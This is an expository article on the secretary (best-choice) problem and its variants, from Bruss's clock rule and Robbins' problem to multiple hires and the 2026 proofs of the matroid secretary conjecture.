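Bruss (1984), in *A Unified Approach to a Class of Best Choice Problems*, got around this by letting the employer track time. Each applicant arrives at a random time during a fixed period, independently of the others and of how good they are. The arrival times all follow the same continuous distribution, which the employer knows. All she knows about n is that it is at least one.

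The employer waits until the chance that any given applicant has already arrived reaches 1/e, or about 37%, and then hires the next applicant who is better than all earlier ones. If a post is open for 30 days and applicants are equally likely to come at any time, she waits 11 days. If 60% of applicants tend to come in the first five days, spread evenly, she waits only about three days.

Bruss proved that this rule succeeds with probability at least 1/e for every n. Dendievel (2015) gives a short proof in *The Unified Approach for Best Choice Modeling Applied to Alternative-Choice Selection Problems*. The proof first replaces each calendar time with the share of the arrival probability that has passed by then. This preserves the order of arrival and makes every arrival time uniform between 0 and 1.

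Suppose the employer waits until time t, and the best applicant arrives at time s. If s is earlier than t, she fails. If s is later than t, she succeeds exactly when no record arrived between t and s, because otherwise she has already hired someone. There are two possibilities:

- Nobody at all arrived before s. Then there was no earlier record, and she succeeds.
- Somebody arrived before s. The best of these earlier arrivals is equally likely to have come at any moment between 0 and s, so with probability t/s that person came before t. In that case nobody between t and s was a record, and she succeeds. Otherwise that person was a record after t, and she fails.

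Either way, her chance of success given s is at least t/s. The best applicant's arrival time is itself uniform, so her overall chance is at least the integral of t/s over s from t to 1, which is t ln(1/t). This is the same curve as in the problem with known n, so its maximum is again 1/e, at t = 1/e.

The number of applicants enters the proof only through the chance that nobody arrived before s, which is (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹. That chance can only help the employer, and it helps most when n is small. Including it gives the exact probability of success, which Bruss (2020), in *On the 1/e-strategy for the best-choice problem under no information*, states as

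(1 − t)ⁿ/n + t × [(1 − t) + (1 − t)²/2 + … + (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)].

With t = 1/e, it falls towards 1/e as n grows:

| Applicants (n) | Success with the clock rule, n unknown | Best possible success, n known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.372 | 0.433 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.399 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.371 |

No rule can guarantee a chance above 1/e of hiring the best applicant for every n, because even when n is known, the best possible chance approaches 1/e as n grows. The post stays empty with probability exactly 1/e for every n, while with known n this probability is only approximately 1/e.

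### Why a clock can replace a count

The employer needs the first batch to be a fair sample of about 37% of the field. If she can only count applicants, she can't tell whether 37 people are 37% of a field of 100 or about 4% of a field of 1,000. She can instead use a clock and refuse everyone who arrives during the waiting period. Each applicant has a 1/e chance of arriving in that period, however many others there are, so she refuses about four people in a field of ten and about 368 in a field of 1,000 without knowing the total.

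The impossibility proof covers only rules based on the order of arrival, so it doesn't apply to an employer who also uses arrival times. The times give her extra information, but she has to know their distribution to use it. Bruss thinks this is worthwhile because it is typically easier to judge when people would apply than how many will.

Small errors in that judgement do little harm, because the curve t ln(1/t) is as flat near its top here as it was for known n. *The Secretary Problem with an Unknown Number of Options*, an earlier paper by Stewart (1981), assumed exponentially distributed arrival times and also found that moderate errors matter little. It matters more whether the arrival times are independent. If all the applicants are students on one course who apply within an hour of their lecturer mentioning the job, the employer either refuses them all or hires the first, because the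 time doesn't indicate what share of the applicants she has seen.

The approach also works when the employer would accept someone other than the best applicant. Bruss and Samuels showed in *A Unified Approach to a Class of Optimal Selection Problems* (1987) that, if the distribution of arrival times is known, the best rule for infinitely many applicants also gives the best worst-case guarantee when the number of applicants is unknown. This holds whatever penalty the employer assigns to each final rank.

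### Improving on the clock rule

The clock rule has the best possible guarantee, but other rules share it. Gnedin (2021) argues in *How to beat the 1/e-strategy of best choice* that the employer faces a trade-off between her chances at different values of n. For example, she could change the rule for cases where nobody has come by time 1/e. The first arrival after that is a record only because there is no one to compare them with, so she could refuse that person with probability 0.4 and wait for the next record. With three applicants, this change raises her chance from 0.390 to 0.407. Her chance also rises for every larger n, though by less and less, and stays the same for two applicants. With one applicant, it falls from 0.632 to 0.379, which is still above 1/e.

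Whether the clock rule is optimal for someone with no information about n was an open question from 1983. In 2020 Bruss withdrew a paper on the question, which a journal had already accepted, after finding an error that invalidated its main theorem. Part of the difficulty was defining "no information". Treating all values of n as equally likely doesn't work, for instance, because it implies that n is probably enormous.

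Bruss and Rogers (2020), in *Answer to an open question concerning the 1/e-strategy for best choice*, showed that the clock rule is not optimal under one interpretation of the question, in which the employer always expects applicants to keep arriving at the average rate she has seen so far. If the first applicant arrives just before time 1/e, the employer has reason to expect few others. Hiring that person succeeds with probability 0.58, compared with 0.29 for refusing them and following the clock rule.

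## Other goals and more information

An employer who knows the number of applicants should refuse the first 37% only if she counts hiring anyone but the best as a failure. With other goals, the share she should refuse at the start can be much larger or smaller. The table gives the best rule for 100 applicants under four goals.

| Goal | Refuse at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the best | 37 | Succeeds with probability 0.371 |
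| Hire the second best | 50 | Succeeds with probability 0.253 |
| Lowest expected rank | 27 | Expected rank of 3.60 |
| Highest expected score, learning only who is a record | 9 | Expected score of 0.905 out of 1 |

### The lowest expected rank

Suppose the employer wants to hire someone whose rank among all applicants is as low as possible on average, where 1 is the best. The classical rule does poorly at this because it often leaves her with the last applicant. With 100 applicants, the person hired under this rule has an expected rank of about 20.

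To do better, she needs to know what final rank to expect from each applicant. The k applicants she has seen divide the scale of quality into k + 1 gaps, and each later applicant is equally likely to fall into any of them. An applicant with relative rank r has r gaps above them, so their expected final rank is

r + r(n − k)/(k + 1) = r(n + 1)/(k + 1).

With five applicants, backward induction goes as follows:

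- If she refuses the fourth applicant, she must take the fifth, whose expected rank is 3.
- At the fourth interview, the four possible relative ranks correspond to expected final ranks of 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8. She should hire in the first two cases and otherwise go on. Before this interview, she can therefore expect (1.2 + 2.4 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.4.
- At the third interview, the expected final ranks are 1.5, 3 and 4.5. Only a record is better than 2.4, so before this interview she can expect (1.5 + 2.4 + 2.4)/3 = 2.1.
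- At the second interview, a record has an expected final rank of 2, which is just better than 2.1. Before this interview she can expect (2 + 2.1)/2 = 2.05.
- The first applicant has an expected rank of 3, so she should refuse.

She rejects the first applicant, accepts the second or third only if that applicant is the best so far, accepts the fourth if that applicant is one of the two best so far, and accepts anyone at the fifth interview. The expected rank of her choice is 2.05, compared with 2.2 for the classical rule and 3 for a random choice.

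The same pattern holds with more applicants. With ten, she refuses the first three, then accepts only the best so far at interviews 4 and 5, one of the top two so far at 6 and 7, one of the top three at 8, one of the top four at 9 and anyone at 10. The expected rank of the applicant she chooses is 2.56. With 100 applicants, she starts accepting the best so far at interview 28, the second best at 48, the third best at 60 and the fourth best at 68. By interview 99, she accepts anyone in the better half so far.

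The expected rank rises with n but never reaches 3.87. Lindley worked on this problem in 1961, but Bruss (2005) notes in *What is known about Robbins' problem?* that Lindley's equations were too crude to establish a limit. Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and Samuels found the limit in 1964.

A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. Let t be the share of a very large field that the employer has seen, so that an applicant with relative rank r has an expected final rank of r/t. Let c(t) be her continuation value, and suppose she currently accepts the s best so far. In a short interval dt, an applicant with any given relative rank appears with probability dt/t. If she hires that applicant, she gets r/t instead of c. The continuation value therefore changes at the rate

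c′(t) = (1/t) × [(c − 1/t) + (c − 2/t) + … + (c − s/t)].

Let t₁ be the point at which she starts accepting records, t₂ the point at which she starts accepting the second best so far, and so on. At each of these points she is indifferent between hiring and going on, so c = s/t at the point where she starts accepting relative rank s. Solving the equation between one point and the next shows that the next point is later by a factor of (s + 2)/s to the power 1/(s + 1). The points approach 1, the end of the search, so multiplying all these factors gives

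1/t₁ = 3^(1/2) × 2^(1/3) × (5/3)^(1/4) × … ≈ 3.8695.

She rejects the first 25.8% of applicants, up to time t₁, so her continuation value stays at 1/t₁ during that period, and this is her expected rank for the whole search. After t₁ she accepts any applicant who is the best so far. From 44.8% she also accepts the second best so far, and from 56.4% the third best.

### The second best

In 1980 Dynkin suggested a different goal to the mathematician Robert Vanderbei: hiring the second-best candidate. In this version, a department wants to hire a postdoc but expects the best candidate to go to Harvard. The solution, given in *Optimal selection of the k-th best candidate* (Lin, Hsiau and Yao, 2017), is to reject the first half of the applicants and then hire the next one who is second best so far.

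Suppose the employer refuses the first m applicants. She hires at interview j if three things happen, and succeeds if a fourth does too:

- No applicant between m + 1 and j − 1 was second best on arrival, which has probability m/(j − 1).
- Applicant j is second best so far, which has probability 1/j.
- Nobody later is better than applicant j. This means that the two best of all n are among the first j, which has probability j(j − 1)/(n(n − 1)).

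- Interview j comes after the first batch, so j is greater than m.

The condition about later applicants decides whether the hire is a success, and the others decide whether she hires applicant j at all. Multiplying the three probabilities gives m/(n(n − 1)), which is the same for every j. There are n − m interviews after the first batch, so her chance of success is

m(n − m)/(n(n − 1)).

The chance of selecting the second-best applicant is largest when m, the number passed over at the start, is half of n, and it approaches 1/4 as n grows. The second best is harder to select than the best because an applicant who ranks second after a share t of the field has been seen is second overall with a probability of only about t², while one who ranks first at that point is best overall with probability t.

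When the goal is to select the third best applicant, the chance of success under the best rule approaches 0.232 as the number of applicants grows. After seeing about 47% of the applicants, the employer should accept anyone who is second best so far, expecting one better applicant to follow. From about 61%, she should also accept anyone who is third best so far. Lin and colleagues also proved that with three or more applicants, the best and the worst are equally easy to select, and every rank in between is harder.

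### The applicant's value as the payoff

Neil Bearden studied a version of the problem in which the employer's payoff is the score of the applicant she hires. Scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The employer never sees them and learns only whether each applicant is the best so far. Bearden showed in 2006 that she should reject about the first √n of the n applicants and then hire the next one who is the best so far.

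A record at interview j is the highest of j scores, so its expected score is j/(j + 1). If c is the first interview at which she would hire, adding up over all the ways the search can end gives an expected score of

1 − 1/(2c) − (c − 1)/(2n).

The term 1/(2c) is the loss from hiring too early, when a record may still be mediocre. The last term is the loss from refusing too many, which makes her more likely to have to take the last applicant. Their sum is smallest at c = √n. With 100 applicants, she refuses the first nine and expects a score of 0.905. Refusing the first 37 would lower her expected score to 0.802.

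The payoff only partly explains this short learning phase. An applicant with final rank R has an expected score of 1 − R/(n + 1), so an employer who sees full relative ranks maximizes her expected score by minimizing the expected rank. With 100 applicants, she would refuse the first 27 instead of the first nine and expect a score of 0.964. Bearden's employer can't tell the second best so far from the worst, so she can't relax her standard gradually. She has to start accepting records early to avoid having to take the last applicant.

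If the employer sees the scores themselves and knows their distribution, this is the problem that Leo Moser adapted from Cayley's lottery in 1956. She hires the current applicant if their score is higher than the score she expects to get by continuing. For scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, that expected score is 0.5 with one applicant left, 0.625 with two and about 0.98 with 100.

### The best applicant, with full information

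Scores also help an employer who wants only the best. Gilbert and Mosteller found in 1966 that with full information her chance of success approaches 0.580 as n grows, compared with 0.368 when she sees only ranks.

She should still hire only a record, but the record's score must now reach a threshold that depends on how many applicants are left. With one applicant left, hiring a record with score x gets the best applicant with probability x, and waiting does so with probability 1 − x, so the threshold is 0.5.

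Now suppose m applicants are still to come. A record with score x is the best overall if all of them score below x, which has probability x^m. If she refuses this record at the threshold, she should hire the next one, because the threshold falls as the search goes on and any later record will have an even higher score. Suppose k of the remaining applicants score above x. The next record is the first of these k to arrive, and it is the best of them with probability 1/k. The threshold is the score at which the two choices are equally good:

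x^m = the sum, over k from 1 to m, of (1/k) × the probability that exactly k of the m score above x.

This gives a threshold of 0.690 with two applicants to come, 0.776 with three, 0.924 with ten and 0.992 with 99. She needs no learning phase because she already knows what a good score is. If the first of 100 applicants scores 0.995, she should hire that person at once.

With two applicants, the rule succeeds with probability 3/4, while an employer who sees only ranks can do no better than 1/2. The advantage persists with many applicants and less demanding goals. In *On optimal stopping problems with full information and rank-dependent reward*, Goldenshluger and Malinovsky (2026) calculated that, with 1,000 applicants, seeing the scores raises the chance of hiring one of the top two from 57% to 80%, and the chance of hiring one of the top five from 86% to 98%.

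When an employer knows only part of the distribution, her gain depends on what is missing. Ferguson reports two results by Joseph Petruccelli from 1980. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a known spread but an unknown mean, she can still reach 0.580 in the limit, because she can estimate the mean from the early applicants' scores. If the scores are uniform on an interval of length 1 and she doesn't know where it starts, the limit is 0.435.

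### The game of googol

In Gardner's game of googol, the opponent has to shuffle the slips, so the player can guarantee the classical chance of success by using only the relative ranks of the numbers. Whether she can guarantee more by using the numbers themselves depends on how well her opponent can hide their scale.

Some ways of choosing the numbers are bad for the player who writes them. If he always writes 1 to n, the other player waits for n and always wins. If he draws each number independently from a distribution she knows, she has full information and wins at least 58% of the time.

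In Ferguson's solution, the opponent first chooses a random upper limit θ, then draws all the numbers uniformly between 0 and θ. The opponent draws θ from a Pareto distribution with density α/θ^(α + 1) for θ above 1, where α is close to zero. This spreads θ over an enormous range. With α = 0.01, θ has about 43 digits on average, but 10 or 80 digits would be unsurprising.

Suppose the player turns over slip j and finds a record above 1. Ferguson showed that its chance of being the largest of all is

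(α + j)/(α + n),

whatever numbers she has seen. A record of 10³⁰ may look enormous, but so would most numbers in this game, and it tells her nothing about whether a larger one is coming. As α approaches zero, the chance approaches j/n, exactly as in the classical problem. The opponent can therefore hold her chance of winning as close as he likes to the classical value.

With two slips, the player who writes the numbers can't completely remove the chooser's advantage. She can pick a positive number T at random and keep the first slip only if its number is above T. She is certain to win if T falls between the two numbers, and otherwise she wins half the time. Her chance of winning is always above 1/2 if T could fall between any two positive numbers, but he can make the difference as small as he likes.

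### Robbins' problem

Combining the two goals with the two kinds of information gives four problems. The table shows the limits for large n.

| Goal | Sees only ranks | Sees scores from a known distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of hiring the best | 0.368 | 0.580 |
| Lowest expected rank | 3.87 | Unknown, between 1.908 and 2.327 |

The unsolved case is Robbins' problem. Herbert Robbins, who died in 2001, presented it at a conference in Amherst in June 1990, saying, "I should like to see this problem solved before I die."

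A simple rule that ignores past scores can give an employer a good result. When m applicants are still to come, she hires the current applicant if the score is at least m/(m + 2). This threshold is 0.980 with 99 to come, 0.833 with ten and 0.333 with one. It is always below the threshold for an employer who wants only the best. Bruss reports that the rule's expected rank never exceeds 7/3, and that the best rule of this kind has a limiting expected rank of about 2.3266. Meier and Sögner (2017), in *A new strategy for Robbins' problem of optimal stopping*, lowered the upper bound slightly, to 2.32614, by combining thresholds with a rule based on relative ranks.

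Lower bounds come from making the problem easier. If every rank below the best counts as 2, the employer minimizes her expected rank by maximizing her chance of hiring the best, which gives 2 − 0.580 = 1.42. The true answer is at least this large, because the real ranks are at least as large as the ones counted here. Bruss and Ferguson used finer versions of this idea to reach 1.908 in 1993, but they stopped there because the computation grows so fast.

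The problem is hard because the best decision depends on every score the employer has seen, including poor ones. Suppose there are four applicants and the third scores 0.40, better than the first two. Hiring the third gives an expected rank of 1.6, since the fourth will be better with probability 0.6. If the employer refuses, she must take the fourth, whose expected rank depends on all three earlier scores because each earlier applicant beats the fourth with probability equal to their score.

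- If the first two scored 0.05 and 0.35, the fourth has an expected rank of 1 + 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1.80, so she should hire the third.
- If they scored 0.05 and 0.10, the fourth has an expected rank of 1 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 1.55, so she should refuse the third.

In both cases the third applicant is a record with the same score, and only the score of someone she has already refused differs. With more applicants, she must consider more scores. Dendievel and Swan (2016) give an explicit solution for four applicants, with an expected rank of about 1.493.

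Three papers from 2026 made progress, but none found the limit. In October, Goldenshluger and Malinovsky gave a recursion that defines the best rule for every n. This answers one of the questions Bruss listed in 2005 about the form of the best strategy. The recursion depends on all past scores, so they could use it only for up to ten applicants. With ten, the expected rank is about 1.79, compared with 2.56 for an employer who sees only ranks.

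In *Algorithms for Robbins' Problem using Markov Decision Processes*, Brice, Bruss and colleagues (2026) had handled larger numbers of applicants in August by dividing the scores into small intervals and remembering only the best few. Remembering three gives an expected rank of at most 2.143 for 50 applicants and 2.222 for 100, and they consider such strategies almost optimal. If they are right, the limit as n grows is probably above 2, because the best expected rank can only rise with n. An employer who knew in advance which of n applicants was the worst could ignore that person and solve the problem for n − 1. A limit above 2 would count against Bruss's tentative 2005 conjecture, extrapolated from the lower bounds, that the limit is below 2.

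Researchers still disagree about whether remembering past scores makes a difference in the limit. Brice and colleagues say a difference has been proved only for a related problem in continuous time. Gnedin and Carreira treat it as established for Robbins' problem too in *Low-dimensional optimal stopping with rank-dependent loss* (2026). They wrote in November that one should not expect a closed-form solution, and that hiring the best is still the only full-information problem of this kind that anyone completely understands.

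## Hiring several people

Every rule so far ends with a single hire. A firm opening a branch may have k posts to fill, and each applicant may have a value to the firm, such as the profit they would bring in. The employer now wants to maximize the total value of the people she hires. She knows n but not the distribution of the values. Applicants still arrive in random order, and her decisions are still final.

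An employer who hires k people can get at most the sum of the k largest values. A rule's competitive ratio is the share of this total that it guarantees on average, whatever the values are. For one hire, the best ratio is 1/e. A rule that hires the best applicant with probability 1/e earns, on average, at least that share of the best value. No rule can guarantee more, because the best applicant may be worth so much that the other applicants' values are negligible.

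### Why more posts are easier

Robert Kleinberg showed in 2005 that an employer filling k posts can, as k grows, get nearly all the value she could have had by seeing every applicant in advance. The shortfall, as a fraction of that value, is of order 1/√k.

Suppose she has 100 posts and a very large field. If she knew the value of the 100th best applicant, she could hire everyone at or above it. The first half of the field contains about 50 of the best 100, with a standard deviation of only 5, so the 50th best applicant in the first half is a good guide to the 100th best overall. With 10,000 posts, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so the typical error falls from 10% to 1%. With one post, the first half has only a one-half chance of containing the best applicant, so it can be a very poor guide.

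An employer filling k posts can fill half of them from the first half of the applicants while also using that half to set a standard for the second. Within the first half, she uses the first quarter of all applicants to set a standard for the second quarter, and so on down to a very small first batch. Each standard is off by roughly the square root of the number of posts it applies to. These errors shrink quickly enough with batch size that they add up to only a few times √k posts, which is a share of order 1/√k of all k.

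She might also want a good chance of hiring each of the k best applicants. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) proved in *As Easy as Rank One* that the loss is then slightly larger. If she uses only ranks, the smallest loss she can guarantee for every one of the k best is of order √(log k/k). The kth best is the hardest to hire reliably because that person is hard to tell from the next few. The kth best never contributes more than 1/k of the total value, so an employer who cares only about the total loses little by missing them often.

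By interview i, about ki/n of the k best candidates should have arrived, so their rule for this goal is to consider anyone whose rank so far is at most ki/n plus a safety margin. The employer hires each of these people with a fixed probability a little below 1, so that she rarely runs out of posts.

Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Strong Matroid Secretary Conjecture and Beyond* that the best ratio for rules based on ranks rises strictly with k, the number of posts. They also report that with two posts, an employer who sees the candidates' values can guarantee a better ratio than one who sees only their ranks.

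### Limits on who can be chosen together

Often the employer can't hire just any k people. She may have one post in each of five departments, so two accountants compete with each other but not with a lawyer. A company building a network faces a similar problem if it is offered links between towns one at a time. It never wants links that form a loop, because the last one connects towns that the others already connect.

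Both of these are examples of a matroid, which is a collection of items together with a rule about which sets of items are allowed. Lin and Wang (2026), in *A 3.1462-Competitive Algorithm for Matroid Secretary*, state the two properties that the rule must have:

- Any part of an allowed set is also allowed.
- If one allowed set is larger than another, the smaller set can take in some item from the larger one and still be allowed.

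In the first example, if one set of hires fills more departments than another, it must fill a department that the smaller set leaves empty, and its hire for that department can join the smaller set. In the second, each link that forms no loop reduces the number of separate pieces of the network by one. A larger set of links therefore leaves fewer pieces, so one of its links must connect two pieces that the smaller set leaves separate.

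If the chooser can see all the items, she can easily find the best allowed set by taking items from most to least valuable and skipping any that can't join those she has already taken. To see why this greedy method works, suppose that another allowed set had a more valuable jth item than hers. Its j best items would form a larger set than her first j − 1, so one of them could have joined those j − 1. That item is worth more than her jth, so she would have taken it before her jth.

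The greedy method can fail without the second property. Suppose a full-time applicant worth 5 needs the same desk as two part-time applicants worth 4 each, who could share it. The greedy method takes the full-time applicant and gets 5, although the two part-timers are worth 8 together. The second property fails here because the pair is the larger allowed set, but neither part-timer can be added to the full-timer. Jack Edmonds proved in 1971 that, among rules with the first property, only matroids guarantee that the greedy method is best whatever the values are.

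### The conjecture

In 2007 Moshe Babaioff, Nicole Immorlica and Robert Kleinberg studied the case where the items of a matroid arrive in random order and the chooser must accept or reject each one immediately. They conjectured that the chooser can attain the same constant share of the best total for every matroid. In a stronger version of the conjecture, this share is 1/e, the same as for a single hire.

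An employer with one post per department can apply the clock rule separately to each department, since the rule works when the number of applicants is unknown. In any given department, she then hires the best applicant with probability at least 1/e.

Networks are harder because a few modest choices can block a very good one. If an employer filling a single post has seen no record since the first batch, the post is still open when the best applicant arrives. But in a network, a company that has accepted links from Paris to Lyon and from Lyon to Marseille can't accept one from Paris to Marseille, even if it is worth more than both. As Abdi and colleagues explain, limiting the number of accepted items doesn't prevent this blocking.

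A natural rule is to refuse the first half of the links, then accept any later link that belongs to the best loop-free set formed from the first half and that link. This rule accepts enough value but can break the constraint. Suppose the first half contains three links worth 1 each, joining a town U to towns A, B and C. The links A–B, B–C and C–A then arrive, each worth 2. The rule accepts all three, but together they form a loop.

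For general matroids, researchers could guarantee only a share that shrinks as r grows, where r is the largest number of items that can be chosen together. Bérczi, Dughmi and colleagues (2026), in *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids*, give the history:

| Year | Guaranteed share, up to a constant factor | The divisor for r = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1/log r | 13.8 |
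| 2012 | 1/√(log r) | 3.7 |
| 2014 | 1/log log r | 2.6 |

The last of these results, by Oded Lachish, remained the best for more than a decade. Researchers proved better guarantees for particular kinds of matroid. For networks, they raised the guarantee from 1/16 in 2007 to 1/3.95 in 2025.

### Singla's proof

In September 2026, Singla proved the original conjecture in *The Matroid Secretary Conjecture is True*. Singla's rule accepts each member of the best set with probability at least 1/4, so its average total is at least a quarter of the best possible total.

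The proof starts from a two-sided version of the game of googol. Each item is a card with a different number on each side. The cards land with a random side up, so the player sees one number on every card. She then turns the cards over one at a time, in random order, and decides at once whether to take each hidden number. The cards she takes must form an allowed set.

Hiring becomes a case of this game if each card has an applicant's value on one side and 0 on the other. When the value lands face up, the hidden side is worth 0, so the card is like an applicant the employer has already seen and refused in a first batch. When the 0 lands face up, the applicant is still to come. To imitate the cards, the employer tosses n coins and refuses as many applicants at the start as there are heads.

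The rule uses a reference set, which is separate from the set of people she has hired:

1. At the start, the reference set consists of the applicants she refused in the first batch.
2. She gives every applicant a turn, in an order that mixes the refused applicants at random among the remaining interviews. On a refused applicant's turn, she considers removing that person from the reference set. On a new applicant's turn, she considers adding them.
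3. She works out the best allowed set within the reference set, with and without this change. If the change would move anyone who has already had a turn into or out of the best set, she abandons it. Otherwise she makes it.
4. She hires a new applicant if she makes the change and the applicant belongs to the new best set.

The people she has hired always belong to the best set within the reference set, because step 3 prevents any later change from pushing them out. They therefore always form an allowed set.

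Singla finds the chance that the employer hires a given member of the overall best set by using the fact that adding one item to a matroid pushes at most one other item out of the best set. A new accountant can displace only the previous best accountant. A new link can form only one loop with the links in the best set, and only the weakest link in that loop drops out.

Suppose Ann belongs to the best set. With probability 1/2, she isn't in the first batch. When her turn comes, the best set that can be chosen from the reference set plus Ann always includes her, because she belongs to the best set even when everyone is available. She displaces at most one person, say Bob, and the employer hires her unless Bob has already had his turn. If Ann and Bob are equally likely to come first, her chance of being hired is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

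The difficulty is that Bob's identity depends on the reference set, which depends on the employer's earlier decisions and therefore on the arrival order. The person Ann displaces might usually be someone who has already had a turn.

Singla's rule avoids this because each step is reversible. In step 3, the employer compares the same two best sets whether adding or removing a person, so the result is the same either way. If we know the order of the turns and the reference set that Ann faces, we can undo the steps one at a time and recover the first batch, so for any fixed order, different first batches lead to different reference sets. Since all first batches are equally likely, all reference sets are too, whatever the order. Ann's reference set therefore contains no information about the order, and Bob is as likely to come after her as before her.

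For the same reason, the employer must update the reference set even when she hires nobody. Otherwise, Singla estimates, she could fill only about √r of r equivalent posts in some cases.

Singla's rule keeps later choices open, as a small network shows. Suppose the first batch contains links worth 4 and 2 that together connect towns U and V. Links worth 1 and 3 then arrive, which connect U and V by another route, followed by a direct link worth 1,000. A company that keeps its accepted links and adds every new one that improves its plan takes the links worth 1 and 3, and then can't take the direct link. Under Singla's rule, the company accepts the link worth 1 but refuses the link worth 3, which would push the accepted link out of the best set. It can then accept the direct link if the refused link worth 2, which the direct link displaces, hasn't had its turn.

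Singla found the algorithm while exploring the problem with ChatGPT and reports that the key idea came after a switch to a newer model, Astra.

### The rule with a single post

With one post, the best set is the best person in the reference set. The employer hires a new applicant who beats that person, provided the person beaten hasn't yet had a turn. She also hires a new applicant if the reference set is empty.

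With two applicants, we can check every case. Let 1 be the better applicant and 2 the other. If 1 is in the first batch, the employer fails. Otherwise there are four equally likely cases:

| First batch | Order of turns | Reference set when 1's turn comes | Hires 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 2 | Empty | Yes |
| Nobody | 2, 1 | Contains 2 | No, she has already hired 2 |
| Applicant 2 | 1, 2 | Contains 2 | Yes |
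| Applicant 2 | 2, 1 | Empty | Yes, she removed 2 on the previous turn |

For each order of turns, the reference set is empty in one case and contains applicant 2 in the other, so the employer cannot infer the order from it. She hires applicant 1 in three of the four cases, so her overall chance of hiring applicant 1 is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

With n applicants, the same argument gives a chance of 1/4 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, or 25.05% for ten applicants. The second term comes from cases where the reference set is empty. An employer who refuses the first half of a large field and hires the next record has a higher chance, 34.7%, but no equivalent of this rule works for every matroid.

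### Closing the gap to 1/e

Several other results appeared within weeks. Abdi and colleagues had independently found a rule that guarantees 1/64 for every matroid. They also proved that 1/e is attainable for linear matroids, and Bérczi and colleagues independently proved the same. In a linear matroid, each item corresponds to a vector, and a set is allowed if none of its vectors is a linear combination of the others. The department and network examples are both linear, but most matroids are not.

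Lin and Wang improved Singla's guarantee from 1/4 to 0.318 for every matroid. Singla's rule protects the position of everyone who has had a turn, including people the employer refused. Lin and Wang's rule protects only those she hired and drops others from the reference set at random times, which leaves more room for later arrivals.

Huang (2026) then proved the strong conjecture in *Settling the Matroid Secretary Problem*, also in September. For every matroid, an employer can hire each member of the best set with probability at least 1/e.

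Huang first imagines a selection made after everyone has arrived. Each applicant arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and p = 1/e.

1. Take everyone who came before time p, and find the best allowed set among them.
2. For each person in this set, find the time σ at which later arrivals push them out of the best set of everyone seen so far. If this never happens, σ is 1.
3. Keep each person with probability ln(σ/p), independently of the others.

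If later arrivals push someone out at time σ = 0.5, that person stays with probability 0.307. Members of the final best set are never pushed out, so their σ is 1 and they stay with probability ln(1/p) = 1 if they came before time p, which happens with probability 1/e. Everyone who stays comes from a single allowed set, so they are allowed together.

No employer could select people this way, since she would have to hire early applicants on the basis of later arrivals. Huang's rule produces a set with exactly the same probabilities by hiring late applicants instead. The employer refuses everyone before time p. When someone arrives at a later time t, she refuses them unless they belong to the best set of everyone seen so far. If they do, she hires them with probability

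(p/t) × D*(A)/D(A),

where A is the set of people she has already hired. D(A) is the chance that the imaginary selection, applied at time t to everyone who came earlier, would keep exactly the people in A. D*(A) is the same chance if the new applicant had been present from the start. If the new applicant can't join the people in A, then D*(A) is 0 and she refuses them, so she never breaks the constraint.

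If the people she has hired follow the probabilities D, averaging over all possible sets A cancels D(A), and her chance of hiring this applicant is p/t. A member of the final best set belongs to the current best set whenever they arrive, so the overall chance of hiring them is the integral of p/t from p to 1. This is p ln(1/p), the same expression as for a single hire, which equals 1/e when p = 1/e.

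Huang had to prove that the hired set keeps following D as time passes. Suppose someone is in the best set of those who have arrived by the end of a short interval from t to t + h. In the imaginary selection, this person came before time p with probability about p/t, and extending the time by h raises their chance of staying by about h/t. Under the real rule, they arrive during the interval with probability about h/t, and the employer hires them with probability p/t. In both cases the probability changes by hp/t², so the two sets of probabilities stay equal.

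The hiring probability must also never exceed 1, so D(A) must be at least (p/t) × D*(A). Huang proved this bound by removing the most valuable applicant, applying the result to the rest, and accounting for every time the removed applicant could have arrived.

If there is one post and the employer hasn't hired anyone, A is empty. D*(A) is then 1, because the new applicant beats all the earlier applicants and would have kept them all out. After many arrivals, D(A) is very close to p/t, the chance that the post is still open. The hiring probability is therefore almost exactly 1, and Huang's rule becomes the familiar one of waiting until time 1/e and then hiring the next record.

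So the guarantee is the same as for a single hire. No rule can guarantee a larger share for every matroid, because the limit of one hire is itself a matroid constraint. The employer needs to know only n in advance, and she can learn the constraints as she goes by checking which sets of the applicants she has met are allowed.

Nobody knows how to calculate Huang's hiring probability quickly, but Huang found a way to make a random decision with exactly that probability without calculating it. Huang developed the proof with ChatGPT Astra, which produced a slower version of the 1/e rule on 19 September. In October, *Multilevel Dynamic Thinning for Matroid Secretary* (Joyce, 2026) gave a rule that uses several reference sets, one inside another, to bring its guarantee as close to 1/e as desired. For a fixed target, the number of checks grows only with n², but it rises steeply as the target approaches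 1/e. A guarantee of 0.355 takes 28 stages, and Joyce's upper limit on the number of checks includes a factor of 2²⁸.

Singla's and Huang's rules assume that applicants arrive one at a time, so they don't directly apply when applicants arrive in groups and the employer can hire several people from the same group. Bérczi and colleagues showed that 1/e is still attainable for linear matroids in this case.

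Many matroids allow a ratio above 1/e, as the results for k interchangeable posts show. However, Abdi and colleagues found a network for which a higher limit on the number of hires doesn't raise the best ratio.

An employer filling one post has an advantage when the field is small. With ten applicants, the chance of hiring the best is 0.399, well above 1/e. In their November paper, Abdi and colleagues proved that this advantage carries over to any linear matroid the chooser knows in advance. If the matroid has n items, the chooser can select each member of the best set with the same probability as an employer can hire the best of n applicants for one post. It is still unknown whether this holds for all matroids. They also used a computer to test a weaker version, which concerns only the total value. Excluding matroids in which no item can be chosen, it held, up to rounding error, for every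 matroid with seven items and for all 1,655 of the 1,723 matroids with eight items that they could check.

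## Two choosers who want different things

When two people choose together, there may be no single best option. Suppose a couple are looking at five flats, A to E. She ranks them A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and he ranks them C, A, E, B, D. Both prefer A to B and D, and both prefer C to E, so they have good reason to avoid B, D and E. That leaves A and C, and they disagree about which is better.

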